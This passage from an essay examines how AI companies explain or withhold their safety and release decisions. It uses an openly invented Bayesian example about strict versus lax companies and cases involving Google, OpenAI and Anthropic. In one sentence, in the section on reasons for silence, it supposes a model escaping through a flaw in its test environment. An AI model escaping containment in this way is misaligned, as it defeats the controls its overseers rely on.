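Other developers have left similar gaps. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, which offers some explanation for the delay, but the label doesn't change the risk from a model people could already use.

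A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said this was because it wasn't a frontier model. Critics could at least dispute that reason, by arguing that the model was more capable than OpenAI implied or that the exemption was too broad.

A company can also publish a change without drawing attention to it. After OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that OpenAI had reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions given extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes, so readers who relied on that list would have thought the old commitment still applied.

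A company can look worse than it is when it doesn't explain a change. In early 2025, Anthropic removed a mention of its 2023 White House commitments from its website. After a watchdog group noticed, Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would make this clearer. Saying so when it made the edit could have prevented suspicion that it had abandoned them.

Departures from oversight bodies don't require long explanations. When Jason Matheny left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the company said he wanted to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of RAND, which he led. Outsiders most need to know whether a trustee left because of a disagreement about safety, and a brief explanation like this one is enough to address that.

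### How much silence should lower trust

An invented example shows how much observers can learn when a company doesn't explain a release. Suppose they think the company is equally likely to apply its framework strictly or laxly. A strict company releases a given model 60% of the time, because it sometimes has to hold the model back. A lax company releases it 95% of the time. Among companies that release the model, 90% of strict ones but only 30% of lax ones can publish a reason that survives outside review. The rest give no explanation.

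Now imagine 1,000 companies of each kind.

| What the company does | Strict | Lax | Chance that it is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the model back | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Releases it with a reason that survives review | 540 | 285 | 65% |
| Releases it in silence | 60 | 665 | 8% |

In the middle row, 600 of the 1,000 strict companies (60%) release, and 540 of those (90%) give a good reason. Of the 1,000 lax companies, 950 (95%) release, and 285 of those (30%) give a good reason. Strict companies are therefore 540 of the 825 that release with a good reason, or about 65%, but only 60 of the 725 that release without giving one, or about 8%.

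Releasing a model without explanation lowers a company's credibility much more than a well-explained release raises it. If each release is independent evidence, a company that releases one model without explanation needs four well-explained releases before observers again think it is more likely to be strict than lax.

The review of a company's stated reason matters as much as the reason itself. Suppose the review is so weak that 80% of lax companies that release a model can pass it. If a company releases a model and gives a reason, the chance that it is strict is then only 42%, compared with 39% for a release about which observers know nothing else. Almost any company can write a plausible explanation, so an unchecked one is very weak evidence that the company is strict.

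These figures are all made up, and the result depends heavily on one assumption, that strict companies can nearly always explain themselves.

### Good reasons to stay silent

A careful company sometimes can't explain its decisions. If a model escapes through a flaw in its test environment, describing the flaw before fixing it could help the next model escape or help an outside attacker. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment were also partly for safety reasons.

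Privacy matters most when a decision is about specific people. A company that publicly explains why it dismissed a safety researcher could damage that person's career and might be sued for defamation. In 2023, OpenAI's directors also had sources to protect, because Murati and Sutskever worked under Altman when they criticised him.

Lawyers often advise silence too. Boards like to have law firms run their internal investigations because attorney-client privilege can keep the findings confidential, as JDJournal explains. If the company publishes the full findings, it may lose that protection, and people could use the findings to sue it. Directors may feel this pressure personally. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members* that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

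Suppose these reasons for silence are common enough that only half of the strict companies that release a model can publish a good reason, while the share of lax ones that do so stays at 30%. Silence then lowers the chance that a company is strict to 31%, a much smaller drop than before. But a good reason raises that chance to only 51%, so observers learn less from both silence and published reasons.

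### Explaining a decision without revealing everything

A company can meet many of these objections by delaying only the details. It can announce at once that it has paused training because of a security flaw, name the rule it applied, and give a date by which it will describe the flaw. Security researchers commonly do something similar when they give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI roughly followed this approach in its September pause, though with some delay.

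When the details have to stay secret for longer, an outside reviewer could examine them confidentially and publish a verdict. A verdict on a release should cover at least these points:

- which rule applied, and whether the company followed it or made an exception
- who made the decision, and whether anyone with a formal role objected
- whether the reviewer saw everything they asked for
- whether the secret material supports the company's stated reason

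None of this would reveal a flaw, a training method or an employee's private business. For a dismissed safety researcher, the verdict could be even narrower and state only whether the person's safety criticism contributed to the dismissal. In the example, confidential review would let strict companies with secret reasons show that their decisions were justified, as other strict companies do by explaining theirs. Silence would then again be strong evidence that a company is lax.

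WilmerHale's review came close to this model, since the lawyers had wide access and OpenAI published their main conclusions. But two directors who had joined the board in the settlement chose the reviewers, and the published findings concerned whether the board could dismiss Altman and whether it had to. A reviewer accepted by both sides and required to answer whether Altman misled the board could have settled much more, even without publishing any documents.

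Confidential review also takes time. OpenAI's took three months, and Altman was back within five days of his removal. For an urgent decision, the directors would have to bring in the reviewer before announcing it.

### Explained decisions that still cost trust

A company can explain a decision fully and still lose credibility. Anthropic openly explained why it dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for its openness but still thought it had broken promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

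When a company is open about breaking a promise, that is evidence of its honesty, but anyone deciding whether to rely on its next promise also needs to know whether the company will keep it. Mowshowitz now expects Anthropic to do whatever its leaders think best, and says outsiders can only decide how much to trust those leaders. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

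An explanation is also useful only to the extent that the listener can check it. According to Toner, Altman gave OpenAI's old board plenty of explanations, which were one reason the board took so long to act. The directors began to seriously doubt his explanations only after Sutskever and Murati, who could compare what Altman told different people, came forward with their own records.
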